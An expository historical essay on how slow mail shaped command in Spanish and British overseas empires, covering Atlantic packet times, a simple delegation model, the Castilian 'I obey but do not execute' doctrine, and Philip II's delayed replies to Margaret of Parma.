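# Communication delay and command failure in early modern transoceanic wars

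## How slow messages limit a distant command

From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, the governments of Spain and Britain fought wars and ran colonies on other continents by letter. Philip II, king of Spain from 1556 to 1598, sent orders from in and around Madrid to governors in Brussels, Mexico City and Manila. Two hundred years later, ministers in London directed armies in North America. Letters still travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. When a minister read a general's report, the situation it described was already weeks or months old, and his answer reached the general later still.

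The message time is the time a letter takes to go one way. The round trip runs from when a commander sends a report to when he receives an order that answers it, so it includes the time the government spends deciding. Economists would call the government the principal and the commander its agent. The principal gives a task, and the agent carries it out, often with knowledge or aims that the principal does not share. An agent has discretion when he may choose what to do without asking first.

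People readily blame slow mail for the famous failures of the period, such as the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 and the British surrenders at Saratoga in 1777 and Yorktown in 1781. Testing that explanation requires knowing how long letters took and which failures faster letters could have prevented.

### How long a letter took

The fullest record concerns the packets, the mail ships that the British Post Office ran from Falmouth in Cornwall. *British Packet Sailings* (Olenkiewicz, 2013) collects their sailing and arrival dates from Lloyd's List and other newspapers. In 1764, a year of peace, eleven packets took between 34 and 63 days to reach New York, averaging 47. The return passage took 25 to 36 days, averaging 30. In 1777, during the American war, the westward average was above 50 days and the slowest passage took 84. One packet that left Falmouth in November 1776 took 105 days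 to arrive. Travel between London and Falmouth added a few days to all of these times.

The evidence is patchier for the route from Madrid to Brussels. Macpherson (2000), reviewing Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*, writes that a good courier could cover up to 185 kilometres a day. The road is roughly 1,600 kilometres long, so the journey would take about nine days at best. Ordinary letters were much slower. Kaislaniemi (2013) found that letters from the English ambassador in Spain usually took one to two months to reach England between 1605 and 1609, although a few arrived in just over two weeks and some took three months.

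Letters for Mexico had to wait for a fleet, and letters for Manila then had to wait for the galleon that crossed the Pacific from Acapulco. The return voyage from the Philippines to America alone took seven or eight months.

| Route | Typical message time | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid to Brussels | Several weeks | 9 days to about 3 months | Courier speed in Macpherson; Spain–England letters in Kaislaniemi |
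| Madrid to Mexico City | 3 to 4 months after the fleet sailed | Months more for a letter that missed the fleet | Rough estimate |
| Madrid to Manila | About 2 years | 18 to 30 months | Half of a round trip of 3 to 5 years |
| London to New York | About 7 weeks | 34 to 105 days | Falmouth sailings in Olenkiewicz, 1764 and 1776–77 |
| New York to London | About 1 month | 25 to 36 days | Falmouth sailings in Olenkiewicz, 1764 |

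Ships took longer to sail from London to New York than to return because North Atlantic winds blow mostly from the west. A square-rigged ship cannot sail nearly straight into the wind, so a captain bound for New York had to zigzag. The Gulf Stream also ran against him. Royal Museums Greenwich's *18th-century sailing times between the English Channel and the coast of America* gives the distance as about 3,000 nautical miles and a typical homeward passage as 25 to 30 days. Further south, the trade winds blow from the east, so Spanish fleets had the wind behind them on the way to Mexico and a harder voyage home.

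### Why a letter might not arrive

Average crossing times do not show how badly a delivery could go wrong. The packet *Swallow* left Falmouth for Quebec in September 1776, met ice and hurricane winds, and returned twelve weeks later with its mail undelivered. Packets skipped some stops in winter. A 1787 Post Office notice signed by Todd, in *New York & Halifax. Mail schedule from March to October*, limited calls at Halifax to those months. In 1763 the *Countess of Leicester* broke up off North Carolina on its maiden voyage, and five people drowned trying to bring the mail ashore. A schooner bound for New York picked up the mail some fifty miles from the wreck, but Olenkiewicz records that the schooner then sank with the mail aboard.

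In wartime, ships carrying messages could also be captured. Of the fourteen packets that Olenkiewicz lists as leaving Falmouth for North America in 1778, American privateers (privately owned warships licensed to seize enemy vessels) took two on the way out and one on the way back. The May mail on one of the captured packets went overboard. Slow cargo ships fared worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atlantic Crossing*, Britain sent thirty-six unarmed supply ships to Boston in the autumn of 1775, and only thirteen arrived.

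Such ships usually sailed in convoys for protection, which delayed them because a convoy waited for its last ship to be ready and then moved at the pace of its slowest. In the Spanish system, sailing dates also determined when people wrote, since anyone who missed a ship had to wait for the next one. *L'empire du soleil couchant*, a study of the link between Manila, Mexico City and Madrid from 1565 to 1609, describes officials, soldiers and clerics who drafted their letters to a precise timetable.

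Governments numbered their letters and sent duplicates by different ships in case one was lost. A letter of August 1779 from Lord George Germain, the minister who ran the American war, to Sir Henry Clinton, his commander in chief in New York, is numbered 43, and one surviving copy is the duplicate. If one outbound packet in seven goes missing, as in 1778, and losses are independent, both copies are lost only one time in 49. But a second copy sent by the next packet is a month older when it arrives, and numbering cannot make letters arrive in order. In 1768 the July mail reached New York nine days before the June mail. The companion entry *Communication Time* points out that in a fast-moving campaign, a commander could receive London's counter-order before the order it cancelled.

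All this makes the round trip longer than the two sailing times added together. A report that left New York by packet on 13 June 1764 reached Falmouth on 16 July. The next packet out sailed three days later, which left barely enough time to ride to London and back and none to decide on a reply. The one after that sailed on 16 August and arrived on 30 September, 109 days after the report was sent. The mail spent 78 of those days at sea. *Atlantic Crossing* gives four months as a reasonable wait for a reply.

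Letters could also be delayed before they sailed. The London Gazette of November 1781 printed a dispatch from Clinton dated 7 September, which reached Whitehall 57 days later, on 3 November. The packet that carried it left New York only in October, so the letter had waited there for more than three weeks. When General William Howe evacuated Boston on 17 March 1776, his newest instructions from Britain were nearly five months old.

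### Four problems that look alike

If letters had arrived instantly, some of the problems in these wars would have disappeared, but many would have remained.

Instant communication would have eliminated stale orders, which are orders based on a situation that has changed by the time they arrive. The harm they do depends on how fast events move as well as how fast the mail travels. A useful measure is the delay ratio, which is the round-trip time for messages divided by the time it takes for the situation, or the decision maker's mind, to change significantly. If a month's marching can transform a campaign, a four-month round trip gives a ratio of four, and detailed orders are close to useless. For a tax that will stand for ten years, the same round trip gives a ratio of about 0.03, and London or Madrid can decide the matter well.

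Faster messages would not have removed overload, which occurs when a centre receives more matters for decision than it can handle in time. Philip II had fourteen councils under him after 1585 and, in Macpherson's summary, insisted on taking every important decision in person. Faster couriers would have brought him more paper and might have made the overload worse, since an agent who can get an answer in a day has more reason to ask.

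Faster messages also do little about agents with aims of their own. The Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands for Philip II, disagreed with the king's designs on England around 1570 and, in Macpherson's retelling of Parker's account, sabotaged them. Quicker letters would not have changed Alba's aims, though they would have let the king discover the sabotage sooner and perhaps replace him.

Slow messages also limit lateral coordination, meaning agreement on action between two agents in the field. In 1781, Clinton in New York and his subordinate Lord Cornwallis in Virginia were a little over 300 miles apart, and *Communication Time* gives eight days for a message between them by water. A faster boat along the coast would have helped if the two men were willing to agree, but a faster ship from London would not have shortened that leg. Commanders can exchange letters daily and still fail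 to act together under a divided command, where they answer to different superiors or one of them can appeal past his own. The Armada of 1588 had to meet an army waiting in Flanders, so it depended far more on lateral coordination than on the post to Madrid.

### When should the centre let go?

A small model makes the trade-off between delay and differing aims precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no actual campaign.

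In a simple model, the best action at any moment is a point on a line, such as the place where an army should stand. The point drifts at random each month by an amount with a mean of zero and a variance of 100, so a typical monthly move is 10 units. The loss from a wrong action is the square of its distance from the best one.

The centre acts on information four months old. Because the drift has no preferred direction, its best guess is that the point has not moved. The variances of independent moves add, so the expected squared error after four months is 4 × 100 = 400. The agent on the spot sees where the point is now, but his bias leads him to choose an action *b* units away from the one the centre would want, so his squared error is always *b*². The centre should therefore delegate as long as *b*² is less than 400, which means a bias of less than 20.

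The bias that the centre should tolerate grows with the square root of the delay. Shortening the delay from four months to one lowers this threshold only from 20 to 10, and a one-day delay lowers it to just under 2. At three years, the shortest round trip to Manila, the threshold is 60. The relevant delay is the age of the centre's information when its order takes effect, which is the whole round trip. A government therefore gains little from faster ships if it then holds the mail for a month.

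The model leaves out a second commander. Suppose two commanders must end up in the same place, and the gap between them adds its own squared penalty. One has a bias of 15 in one direction, the other 15 in the opposite direction. Each passes the test on his own, since his squared error of 225 is less than the 400 expected from a stale order. But they finish 30 units apart, so the gap adds 900 to their combined individual errors of 450, for a total penalty of 1,350. If the centre had sent both the same stale order, each would have had an expected squared error of 400, but there would have been no gap between them, and the total would have been only 800. A third arrangement could do better than either, but only if the commanders were willing to compromise and agree on a common point. Even if each knew only where the other had stood eight days before, the drift in that time would add an expected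 squared error of only about 26.

### What the economists found

The model assumes that the agent's reports are honest but late. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which reports arrive at once but the agent may slant them to get his way. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, examined whether a principal should delegate a decision to a better-informed agent or ask for the agent's advice and then decide himself. The principal does better by delegating as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to his uncertainty about the situation.

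An example in Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 framework, which Dessein used, shows why. The right action lies anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the agent wants 10 more than the principal does. If the principal believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 to all of them, and the principal, knowing this, would stop believing him. The agent can credibly report only whether the right action is below or above 30. The principal then picks the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the right action is exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is halfway between the two, so he gains nothing by lying. The expected squared error is about 308, compared with 100 if the principal delegated the decision and the agent chose 10 too high.

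In that example, the principal does better to delegate even though no message is late. With no usable report, the principal's expected squared error is about 833, so delegation is better until the agent's bias reaches the square root of that, about 29. As in the drift model, the centre should compare the agent's bias with the typical size of its own error. That error comes from the agent's guarded reports as well as from delay, so faster mail weakens the case for discretion but does not remove it.

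Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. Other economists have found cases where the main result fails. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, showed that asking for advice can beat delegation when the principal does not know how biased the agent is. Ministers were often in that position with generals they had barely met. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that sharing control with an agent can be best when two activities reinforce each other, because the agent then reports more truthfully, but is never best when one activity substitutes for the other. The advantage of delegation at small biases also depends on the decision being a choice along a continuous scale, with errors in either direction equally harmful. *Accept or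 Reject* reaches a different result for yes-or-no decisions, which are much closer to a commander's choice of whether to sail or to fight.

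## "I obey but do not execute": the Spanish law of suspended orders

Castilian law gave the king's agents a temporary veto over his orders. A viceroy, the king's deputy in Mexico City or Lima, could answer a royal order he thought harmful with *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not execute." This recognised legal procedure let him suspend the order while acknowledging the king's right to command him. He then wrote to Spain to explain why he had not enforced it.

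Castilian kings had accepted the rule "I obey but do not execute" more than a century before Columbus sailed, so it did not originate in the king's distance from his American colonies. In Latin American popular culture, however, the phrase stands for a long habit of disregarding the law, as Golding notes in *The King's Living Image*, a 2018 review of Alejandro Cañeque's book of the same name. On that view, colonial officials ignored the king because he was too far away to stop them.

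### A rule about the king's own letters

Fourteenth-century Castile had no single body of law. Towns had their own privileges and customs, and the royal chancery kept issuing letters that contradicted them, often at a private petitioner's request. In *La idea medieval de contrafuero en León y Castilla*, Bermejo Cabrero (2021) describes officials who held royal letters that settled the same question in opposite ways, each with penalties for failing to carry it out. At Toro in 1371, Henry II admitted to the Cortes, the assembly in which towns petitioned the king, that persistent petitioners had got unlawful letters out of him.

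Historians usually trace the formula to the Cortes of Briviesca in 1387, but Bermejo Cabrero quotes John I using it at Burgos eight years earlier. The king said that letters obtained against the law should be obeyed but not executed until someone raised the matter with him. At Briviesca he went further, declaring that his own unlawful letters would have no effect even if they contained a clause expressly overriding the law they broke or the Briviesca rule itself.

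The grounds for objecting were older still. The *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century law code, listed five kinds of defective letter, and the remedy depended on what the letter damaged:

- A letter against the Catholic faith had no force.
- If a letter damaged the king's own rights, officials had to suspend it and tell him.
- If it damaged the common rights of a town, they could ask him to withdraw it, but they had to comply if he insisted.
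- A private person who claimed that a letter wronged him had to show the king why.
- A letter that took one man's property for no reason and gave it to another broke natural law and was void, although the king could take property for the common good if he paid for it.

In the middle three cases, officials and subjects could delay the king but not overrule him. While they waited for his answer, officials tried to prevent anything irreversible. They did not carry out a death sentence that rested on a disputed letter. If the letter ordered the seizure of goods, they held the goods provisionally or left them alone.

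The crown itself took the practice to America. Angeli (2012), in *Palabras que no fueron olvidadas*, quotes a royal order of 1508 to Diego Colón, Columbus's son and the new governor of the Spanish Caribbean. King Ferdinand wrote that he might have sent some letters to the Indies on bad information. If any would do harm, Colón was to obey it but delay executing it, and write at once for instructions.

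### How to suspend an order

The procedure often began with a *suplicación*, an appeal from the people whom the order would hurt to the official who had to enforce it. The official then decided whether to suspend the order. By custom he kissed the royal document and held it above his head to show obedience. If he suspended the order, he declared that he would not execute it for the time being and reported his reasons to the Council of the Indies, the body in Spain that governed the colonies in the king's name. The Council could repeat the order, change it or drop it. If it repeated the order, the official could suspend it again. Some officials did this hoping that the proposal would stall through bureaucratic inertia, according to *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan 2018), the Spanish translation of a 1960 article.

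The written law gave officials fairly narrow grounds for suspending an order. Under a 1628 summary of colonial law quoted by Angeli, ministers and judges had to obey but not execute decrees that someone had obtained by *obrepción* (telling the king something false) or *subrepción* (hiding something true). They had to report their reasons at the first opportunity. The *Recopilación* of 1680, the crown's compilation of the laws of the Indies, kept this rule as law 22 of book 2, title 1. Law 24 of the same title covered orders that might do harm even though nobody had deceived the king. Officials normally had to execute these despite an appeal, and could suspend them only to avoid notorious scandal or irreparable damage.

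Phelan's main example comes from New Spain, which covered roughly present-day Mexico. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indian population, but settlers and clergy still demanded as much Indian labour as before. Royal decrees of November 1601 and May 1609 would have cut that labour sharply. The viceroys and the Audiencia, a high court that also advised the viceroy, accepted that the Indians needed relief. But they expected the cuts to turn a threat of hunger in the cities into famine, so they obeyed the decrees but did not execute them.

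Phelan estimates that one exchange of letters between the Council and its colonial officials took one to two years. Officials could therefore delay an order for two to four years by suspending it, then suspending it again when it came back. Meanwhile, the suspension left in place the conditions that were harming the Indians of New Spain.

### The New Laws in Mexico and Peru

In November 1542 the emperor Charles V, Philip II's father, signed the New Laws in Barcelona. They mainly targeted the encomienda, a royal grant that gave a settler the tribute of an Indian community in return for defending it and teaching it Christianity. Many holders behaved like feudal lords and worked the Indians brutally. The New Laws abolished forced personal service and barred settlers from leaving their grants to their heirs.

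An inspector, Francisco Tello de Sandoval, brought the laws to New Spain and published them in March 1544. The settlers appealed. With the support of the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, Tello suspended the clauses they feared most, and envoys sailed to Spain to argue the settlers' case. In October 1545 Charles revoked the limit on inheritance, and New Spain had no revolt.

Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, received hundreds of complaints and appeals on his way to Lima and refused to suspend any of the laws. Gonzalo Pizarro, a rich encomienda holder and the younger brother of Peru's conqueror, gathered an army. In August 1544 he wrote to the judges of the new Audiencia in Lima, asking them to suspend the laws until the king had heard the settlers and issued a second order, which he promised to obey. The judges accepted the appeal, arrested the viceroy and put him on a ship for Spain. Núñez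 Vela got free, raised troops and died at the battle of Añaquito on 18 January 1546. Charles had revoked the inheritance limit three months earlier, but the news could not yet have reached Peru.

Suspending the laws may have helped save Mexico, and enforcing them may have helped ruin Peru, but much else differed between the two colonies. Mendoza had governed New Spain for more than eight years, whereas Núñez Vela was a newcomer in a newly created office. The Spaniards in Peru had recently fought a civil war over the city of Cuzco, so they already had armed followings and grudges. One clause of the New Laws took encomiendas away from people implicated in that war, which threatened almost every holder in Peru but hardly anyone in Mexico.

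Núñez Vela also faced a divided command, because the judges answered to the crown and not to him. He fell out with them in Panama, where he began enforcing the laws without consulting them, and faster mail from Spain would not have ended the quarrel. He then sailed for Peru without them. When the judge Diego Vázquez de Cepeda reached Lima, he lodged in the house where Pizarro's supporters held their secret meetings.

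It is unclear whether news of the revocation would have prevented the battle. It might have led many of Pizarro's followers to desert him, since the revocation gave them what they had asked for, but it did not satisfy Pizarro himself. The emperor's envoy, Pedro de La Gasca, wrote to him in September 1546 to announce the revocation and a general pardon. Early the next year, La Gasca's messenger asked Pizarro whether he trusted the king, and Pizarro said no. He fought on until La Gasca's army defeated him in April 1548. But when he refused the offer, he already had a viceroy's death to answer for, so his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done if the same offer had reached him in 1545.

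Historians disagree about whether Pizarro's legal case was ever sincere. Guillermo Lohmann Villena argued in 1977 that Pizarro and his lawyers used obsolete medieval doctrines to disguise ambition. Angeli replies that the doctrines were still in use, and cites a letter of February 1546 in which Charles blamed the viceroy for refusing to admit appeals. This letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because Charles was trying to coax an armed man back to obedience and had good reason to be polite about his arguments. The order of 1508 and the suspension in Mexico support Angeli better. Pizarro had a right to appeal, and he legally became a rebel when he refused to obey after the king had answered.

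### Who checked the officials

An official who suspended an order claimed to know better than the king, and the crown needed a way to find out whether he was lying. Every crown appointee except the clergy faced a *residencia*, a judicial review, when he left office. A specially appointed judge took accusations from the public, heard the official's defence, passed sentence and sent his findings to the Council of the Indies for final review. The usual penalties for serious offences were heavy fines, confiscation of property and prison.

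The crown could also order a *visita*, a secret inspection, at any point in an official's term, and generally did so in a crisis. A general inspector could question anyone, including the viceroy and the archbishop. Phelan thinks it debatable whether the viceroy or the inspector held higher authority during a *visita*. Tello de Sandoval, who agreed with Mendoza to suspend the New Laws in Mexico, was also investigating him under such a commission.

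The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared both procedures to gusts of wind in the street, which only stir up dust and rubbish and make people cover their heads. He was hardly neutral, since he was investigated himself, but other evidence supports his criticism. Phelan notes that the authorities in Spain often reversed or altered *residencia* sentences, which suggests that some judges were biased or that some defendants had friends at court. Churchmen complained too. Owensby (2015), in *The Theater of Conscience in the “Living Law” of the Indies*, cites the friar Jerónimo Moreno, who warned in 1637 that an official might pass his *residencia* by forcing or tricking the Indians he had wronged into settling with him. A generation later Alonso de Peña Montenegro, who had served as a judge in Quito, accused some *residencia* judges of taking money to approve injustices.

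Even an honest *residencia* came years late if a viceroy had suspended an order early in his term. Letters from his rivals were quicker. The crown appointed the Audiencia judges and treasury officials, and they wrote directly to the Council, as bishops did. The crown gave these officials overlapping duties so that none of them could control the information reaching Spain. Town councils and wealthy settlers also sent petitions. A viceroy who invented a famine to justify a suspension had to expect that a hostile judge would send his own account on the same fleet.

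This check caused constant quarrels over jurisdiction and added to Philip II's excessive workload. In Peru it failed outright when the judges used their independence to help depose the viceroy they were supposed to advise.

### Orders that nobody could obey

Phelan drew on the economist Andrew Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry to explain why a crown that distrusted its officials would allow them to suspend its orders. In Frank's model, superiors set several standards that partly contradict one another, and they leave the order of priority unclear. Subordinates cannot meet every standard, so they choose among them based on their own interests and their guess about which ones their superiors will check. The superiors can later hold them responsible for any standard they missed.

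Phelan argued that Spanish America worked in much the same way. The crown told its officials to protect the Indians and also to keep the colonies profitable, which meant exploiting Indian labour. After the epidemic of 1576 they could not do both. The Council added to the confusion by sending identical decrees to every Audiencia in the empire, so it sometimes governed the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. An official had to work out what the Council really wanted, and if he guessed badly, he could lose his post or go to prison.

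On this account, the wide gap between Spanish law and colonial practice was a necessary part of the system. Contradictory orders gave officials a say in policy, because the Council often changed its instructions in response to their objections. They also let the crown decide afterwards which failures to punish, which kept officials attentive to its wishes.

The theory explains why the crown put up with so much non-compliance, but it is hard to test because it fits whatever an official did. Enforcing an order showed the crown's authority, and suspending it showed the system's flexibility. Phelan wrote that he was offering few new data and described the essay as a trial run. He also attributed many of the contradictions to the Council's ignorance of local conditions, which suggests that the crown may have arrived at a useful arrangement by accident. He said little about the incentives this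 arrangement created. An official who cannot know which rule he will answer for may do better to cultivate friends at court than to try to guess the right one.

### Conscience, justice and self-interest

In Phelan's account, officials are mostly calculating their chances. Cañeque, as Golding summarises him, thinks we should start from what they believed about government. Spaniards pictured the state as a human body with the king as its head, and a viceroy was the king's living image, with the same duty to do justice. If a royal order was unjust, the viceroy served the king by not enforcing it. This reading also better explains the words "I obey." Spain held its American territories without a standing army for most of the colonial period, so the king's authority depended heavily on public displays of respect.

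Owensby describes a similar duty among lesser officials, though he does not discuss the formula by name. Spanish jurists held that the king discharged his conscience by appointing officers to do justice for him. An officer who knowingly did wrong under a valid order had therefore sinned and owed restitution to those he had harmed.

In September 1690 the Audiencia in Mexico City sent a notary, Juan Rodríguez, to put a Spaniard named Juan Moreno de Acevedo in possession of some land near two Indian towns in Tlaxcala. Rodríguez found that the boundary markers in the document did not match the field. He told Moreno that he would not "burden his conscience" and walked away. Moreno found another notary. The towns then cited Rodríguez's refusal in a petition to the Audiencia, which withdrew its order, and in 1706 they won the land.

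Owensby is cautious about this case because Rodríguez may have wanted to stay out of a long lawsuit and risked little by refusing. Owensby also says that this is the most explicit appeal to conscience he has found in an actual court record. A better test would be an official who suspended an order knowing that it would end his career. Under Phelan's theory, such cases would be rare.

The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. In 1544 and again after 1601, the suspensions protected people who lived off Indian labour and harmed the Indians. Friar Moreno wrote that most judges and royal officers in the Indies did not even go to confession, because their consciences did not trouble them. Golding, following Cañeque, accepts that viceroys could abuse the formula. But much of the abuse probably did not involve the formula at all. An official who formally suspended a decree had to send written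 reasons to people who could punish him. If he wanted to profit quietly from Indian labour, it was safer to say nothing and let the decree lapse.

### Did distance create the formula?

Slow mail cannot explain the rule's origin, because a rider could cross fourteenth-century Castile in a week or two. John I issued faulty letters because petitioners misled him and his chancery did not check its earlier grants. The rule also stayed in force in Spain itself. The Castilian law compilation of 1567 repeated it, and Angeli cites a royal order from 1817 that still used the phrase.

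The legal grounds support the same conclusion. *Obrepción* and *subrepción* concern what the king knew when he signed, so a letter could be defective from the start. Neither covers an order that was sensible when the king gave it but had since become outdated. An official could suspend such an order only if it would now cause scandal or irreparable damage. Rodríguez's order was wrong about a field only about a hundred kilometres from the court that issued it. The managers in Frank's Soviet factories had telephones but still had to choose among contradictory targets.

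Distance made the formula matter more. The king knew less, and petitioners at court had an advantage over the people their petitions would affect, who might not hear of them for months. Distance also made suspensions longer. A Castilian official might hold a letter for a few weeks, while a viceroy in Mexico held a decree for a year or two. For a labour law meant to last decades, that gives a delay ratio of 0.1 or less, so the crown could tolerate the wait.

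The formula permitted an official to leave things as they were while he wrote home, but not to substitute his own plan. War rarely allows such a pause. The formula would have been little use to the Duke of Medina Sidonia, who kept to his orders as commander of the Armada in 1588, because a fleet in enemy waters cannot wait while a letter goes home.

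## Philip II's government by letter, 1556–1598

A viceroy who suspended an order had to explain himself in writing, which added to the many papers Philip II already received. Philip governed almost entirely on paper. He sailed home from the Netherlands in 1559 and never left Spain and Portugal again, so he ruled the rest of his empire through letters and deputies. Even people at court had trouble getting an answer from him in person. Macpherson writes that his audiences often ended without a decision.

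Philip's answers could be late because letters travelled slowly or because he took a long time to reply. His letters to Brussels give the dates of the letters he was answering, so we can estimate how much of the delay came from each cause.

### From a report to an order

In 1574, a good courier took about twelve days to carry a report from the governor in Brussels to Madrid. Clerks then deciphered any coded passages, and a secretary summarised the report for the Council of State, which advised the king on war and foreign affairs. After the councillors discussed it, the secretary recorded their opinions in a *consulta*, a written recommendation to the king. Philip worked through these alone in a small office. According to Pitts Theology Library's *SPAIN. SOVEREIGN (1527-1598 : PHILIP)*, he put off decisions as often as he made them.

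Mateo Vázquez, the king's private secretary from 1573 to 1591, often added a cover note to the papers he sent Philip, who wrote his reply by hand. If Philip wrote a question instead of a decision, the paper went back to a minister and then returned to the king. Once he had decided, a secretary drafted the order and Philip could correct the draft. A courier could leave only after clerks had made a fair copy, put the sensitive parts into cipher and brought it back for Philip to sign.

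Historians have to piece this correspondence together because, after 1868, the debt-ridden Count of Altamira sold the archive that held the private secretaries' papers. A bookseller bought part of it by weight and began selling it as wrapping paper. Parker (2020) explains in *The Altamira Collection and the history of the Dutch Revolt* that a governor's letter may now be in Geneva, Vázquez's note on it in London and the king's reply in New York.

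People could also bypass the councils by addressing an envelope "to the king in his own hand", which sent it straight to the private secretary. This made it harder for a council to hide bad news from Philip, but it also gave him more to read.

Couriers stopped for little except fresh horses, but once a letter reached court, it could be delayed until the council met, a missing enclosure turned up, the king returned from one of his country houses, or he made up his mind.

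### The pile on the desk

We can only estimate from surviving papers how much Philip read and wrote. Parker puts his handwritten notes in the Altamira archive in the tens of thousands. In 1959 Carlos Riba García published half of one volume of the notes Philip exchanged with Vázquez, which filled 436 printed pages. The archive once held at least 100 similar volumes, which at that rate would fill about 87,000 pages. This estimate is rough because the volumes varied a lot in length.

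Philip's correspondents were prolific too. Parker quotes a researcher who transcribed 2,500 letters by Juan de Zúñiga, the Spanish ambassador in Rome. About 80 per cent date from 1577 to 1579, so Zúñiga wrote nearly two a day on average in those years, and on one day he wrote 17. Many of these letters went to people other than the king, but Philip also received letters from several other ambassadors and from his viceroys, governors and generals.

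In 1584 a contemporary complained that Philip trusted nobody else and spent so long on trifles that he could not settle the most important questions. The Herald quotes this remark in its review of Parker's later biography of the king. In the 1570s Philip's grand almoner told him that he had shut himself in a tower without doors or windows, a complaint that the historian J. H. Elliott repeats in a 1997 review for The New York Review of Books.

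Philip's own words support the accounts of his courtiers, although those who wanted more of his time had a motive to exaggerate. He wrote that business weighed on him so heavily that he did not know what he was saying or doing (Carr 1998, *Managing a global empire*). He also complained that he had too few helpers and suspected some of them of obstructing him.

Philip tried to reduce his workload by delegating, setting priorities and having long papers condensed. Macpherson thinks these remedies had little success because Philip still kept every important decision for himself. His upbringing may have made things worse. According to Hume's *Philip II. of Spain*, Philip's father, Charles V, taught him to listen to all his counsellors and trust none of them. A king who distrusts his advisers has to check their summaries against the originals, so the summaries save him little reading.

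### Brussels waits for an answer

Philip's half-sister Margaret, Duchess of Parma, governed the Netherlands for him from 1559 to 1567. The laws there punished heresy with death, and many of the nobles on her council wanted Philip to relax them. Early in 1565 they sent one of their number, the Count of Egmont, to talk to the king in Spain. Egmont came home with an account of the king's wishes that did not seem to match the letters Philip then sent from Valladolid. In a letter of 22 July, Margaret reported the resentment this caused.

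Philip replied on 17 October from his estate in the woods near Segovia. He denied any contradiction, told Margaret to support the inquisitors, and said that this was no time to change the law. He wrote that asking more councils in the Netherlands for advice would waste time because his mind was made up. *Texts concerning the Revolt of the Netherlands* (Kossmann and Mellink, 1974) prints an abridged text of the letter.

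The letter reached Brussels in early November. Its contents dismayed Margaret and her adviser Viglius, according to Motley's *The Rise of the Dutch Republic*, and the provincial and local authorities did not learn of them until 18 December, 149 days after Margaret wrote. Couriers took about a month of that time, the court in Spain about 75 days, and Brussels about six weeks.

Margaret's letter probably arrived in early August, while an Ottoman army was besieging Malta, which may explain why Philip set it aside. The delay itself did little harm. The heresy laws dated from his father's reign, so an order to enforce them was as current in November as it would have been in August. Philip knew what the nobles wanted, and he would have refused it even if he had answered sooner.

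Delay mattered much more the following year. In April 1566 a league of nobles petitioned Margaret to suspend the inquisition and the heresy laws until the king decided on them. They also wanted him to replace the laws with new ones drafted with the States General, an assembly of delegates from the provinces. Margaret promised to forward the petition and told the inquisitors to proceed with discretion. Protestants took that as permission to worship and began holding armed open-air services outside the large towns. Her advisers saw only two options, fighting or giving way on some points, and thought fighting would be very difficult.

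Margaret wrote to Philip about this on 4 May, 29 May, 21 June, 7 July and 19 July. He did not answer until 31 July, explaining that he had been waiting for two noblemen, the Baron of Montigny and the Marquis of Bergen, who were to bring him further information and advice. Montigny arrived without all the papers. Bergen fell ill on the way and sent his papers on from his sickbed, but the advice was not among them.

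In this letter, which Kossmann and Mellink also print, Philip agreed to let the inquisition cease, since the bishops could now do its work. Margaret could issue a general pardon if the leagues broke up. He also agreed to soften the heresy laws, but she had to send him a draft to approve. He promised to visit by the following spring but never did.

Philip's letter reached Brussels around 12 August, as crowds were beginning to smash images in churches. He had designed his concessions to satisfy a league of nobles, but Margaret now faced riots. In his next dispatch he offered her money, and German troops that he was still negotiating to hire. Even if he approved the draft law on the day he received it, she could not have his answer before early September. She did not wait for it, and later in August she allowed Protestants to keep preaching wherever they already did, although Philip had just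 told her to use soldiers to hinder their meetings.

| Margaret wrote | Philip replied | Days until his answer reached Brussels | On the road | At court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 1565 | 17 October 1565 | About 105 | About 30 | About 75 |
| 29 May 1566 | 31 July 1566 | 75 | At least 24 | At most 51 |
| 7 July 1566 | 31 July 1566 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 19 July 1566 | 31 July 1566, in a postscript | 24 | 24 | Less than 1 |

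The table uses an assumed twelve days for a courier's journey from Brussels, because Margaret's letter of 19 July arrived just before Philip finished his own on the 31st. Montigny, who carried the letter of 29 May, may have travelled more slowly.

Philip could answer quickly when he had already made up his mind, as the last row shows. Margaret had written on 19 July about calling the States General, and he added a postscript forbidding it. Her earlier requests were harder for him because granting them meant giving up things he believed he owed to God.

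If a month was enough to transform the situation in Brussels that summer, a 75-day round trip gives a delay ratio of 2.5. Courier time alone would give a ratio of 0.8. The post was therefore just fast enough for Philip to keep up with events, but the time spent at court put him well behind. Distance also caused some of the delay at court. Had Margaret's advisers been in the next room, Philip could have questioned them in an afternoon instead of waiting for two noblemen to travel from Brussels.

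An earlier answer might not have prevented the revolt. Philip's concessions might have calmed the nobles for a while if he had sent them in June, but he had a notary record that they had been extorted from him and did not bind his conscience. He also doubted that they would satisfy the Protestants, who wanted complete religious liberty, and he may have been right. In April 1567 he sent the Duke of Alba from Spain to suppress the revolt by force.

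### A governor who did not want to go

Faster letters would have helped Philip even less in the 1570s. By 1573 he wanted Luis de Requesens, his governor in Milan, to replace Alba in Brussels. Philip wrote to Requesens in January, April, June, August and October of that year, and Parker says that all five letters combined bribes and threats to make him accept. This took nine months because Requesens did not want the job, not because of the post from Spain to Milan.

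After less than three months in the Netherlands, Requesens was begging an ally on the Council of State to get him out. He wrote in February 1574 that expelling the enemy would take a great miracle, and that even then the king could not afford to hold what he had won. He saw no remedy except for Philip to come in person. Cardinal Granvelle, once Margaret's chief adviser, had already warned that the king could never raise enough to pay what he owed, especially to the soldiers. That year Philip wrote that he was trembling with fear at what the next post from Flanders would bring.

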